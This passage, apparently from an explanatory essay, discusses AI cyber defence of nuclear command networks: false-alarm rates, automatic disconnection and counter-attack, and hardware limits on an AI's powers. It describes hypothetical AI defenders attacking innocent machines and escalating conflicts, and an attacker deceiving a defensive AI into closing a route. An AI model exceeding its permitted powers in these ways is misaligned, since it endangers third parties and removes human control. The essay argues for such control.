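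A nuclear command network should have less traffic, but intrusions should also be much rarer. With 10,000 events a day, the same AI would raise ten false alarms daily. If a real intrusion happened once in ten years, the staff would see about 36,500 false alarms for each real one. They might well have stopped paying attention by the time the real one came.

Ignoring a false alarm is harmless, but if the AI disconnected a machine after every alarm, it would make ten wrong disconnections a day on this quiet network. Any of them might cut off a warning display or a route for launch orders. The network produces 3.65 million events a year, so keeping wrong disconnections below one a year would require a false-alarm rate below one in 3.65 million, or 1/3,650 of the AI's rate in this example.

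An attacker could also cause false alarms deliberately. If it made harmless traffic on a communication link look hostile, the defender could shut the link down, and the attacker would not need to break it. Automatic disconnection therefore helps meet the "never" half of the always/never requirement but makes the "always" half harder to meet.

### Automatic counter-attack

An AI that only guards a network can defend it without touching anyone else's computers. An AI meant to defend against hostile AIs in general would often have to stop them where they were running, which might mean breaking into a company's data centre or a foreign government's network. One argument for doing this quickly is that taking down the attacker's computers can stop the current attack and prevent the next one.

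False alarms do far more harm if the defensive AI can strike back. An AI that raised 1,000 false alarms a day would launch 1,000 attacks a day on innocent people's machines. Better checks might reduce this to one a year, but that one attack could hit a foreign missile-warning network. Attackers also work through other people's computers, so the machine that appears to be attacking may belong to a hospital they have hacked. A hostile AI could run on several computers at once, in which case destroying one copy would not end the attack.

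Two automatic defenders could also start a fight that neither government wanted. One country's AI might mistake a routine scan from a rival's network for an attack and break into that network to stop it. The rival's AI would then detect a real intrusion and retaliate. Both would have followed their rules, yet within minutes each government would find foreign software near its nuclear forces and might conclude that the other was preparing for war. A third party could provoke this deliberately, since Lohn expects AI to be good at imitating the style of known hacking groups.

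Defenders of a nuclear command network can usually contain an intruder without leaving their own network, so it is hard to justify giving a machine permission to counter-attack. People should decide whether to counter-attack, after checking who the attacker is and what else the target computer does.

### Limits on what the defender may do

The safest arrangement is for the AI only to advise. False alarms then waste only time, but an intruder may finish before anyone acts. Requiring a person to approve each action can become a formality, because someone who receives 1,000 requests in an eight-hour shift has less than 30 seconds for each.

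It makes more sense to set the AI's powers in advance, according to how much harm a mistake would cause. Lohn suggests delaying dangerous activity, such as large file transfers, until a person approves it. An AI could impose these delays by itself on most of a nuclear organisation's computers, because a false alarm would only hold up a file for an hour. Delaying a launch order or a missile warning for even a few minutes could be disastrous, so the AI should not be able to delay either, however confident it is.

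Engineers can also limit the harm with a device outside the AI. Suppose four routes carry orders to a missile base, and a simple switch prevents the AI from turning off more than one at a time. If each route works 90% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or one in 10,000. An attacker who deceived the AI could get it to turn off one route, which would raise the chance of losing all four to 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or one in 1,000, but no higher. The switch could be simple enough for engineers to prove that it works as specified, which nobody can do for a large AI model.

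The drawback of this protection is that if a real intruder gets into two routes, the AI can close only one, and people have to decide about the other. That is probably the right tradeoff for launch orders, but an office could let its network's AI close far more routes.

The staff must also be able to manage without the AI, in case they have to switch it off. RAND recommends fallback options for military systems that use AI, and the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* calls for secondary systems that people have rehearsed using. People lose skills they never practise, so a team that had left its network to an AI for ten years might be afraid to turn it off even with good reason to suspect it.

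None of these limits would be easy to impose on a general defender. No government could install such switches in every network the AI might enter, and Russia, China and the United States are unlikely to accept one another's choice of which AIs to stop. A more realistic plan is for each country to run its own network guards and share warnings about new attacks. Even rivals have some interest in sharing warnings about an AI that nobody controls. But a useful warning may reveal a flaw that the sender has not yet repaired, which a rival could exploit.
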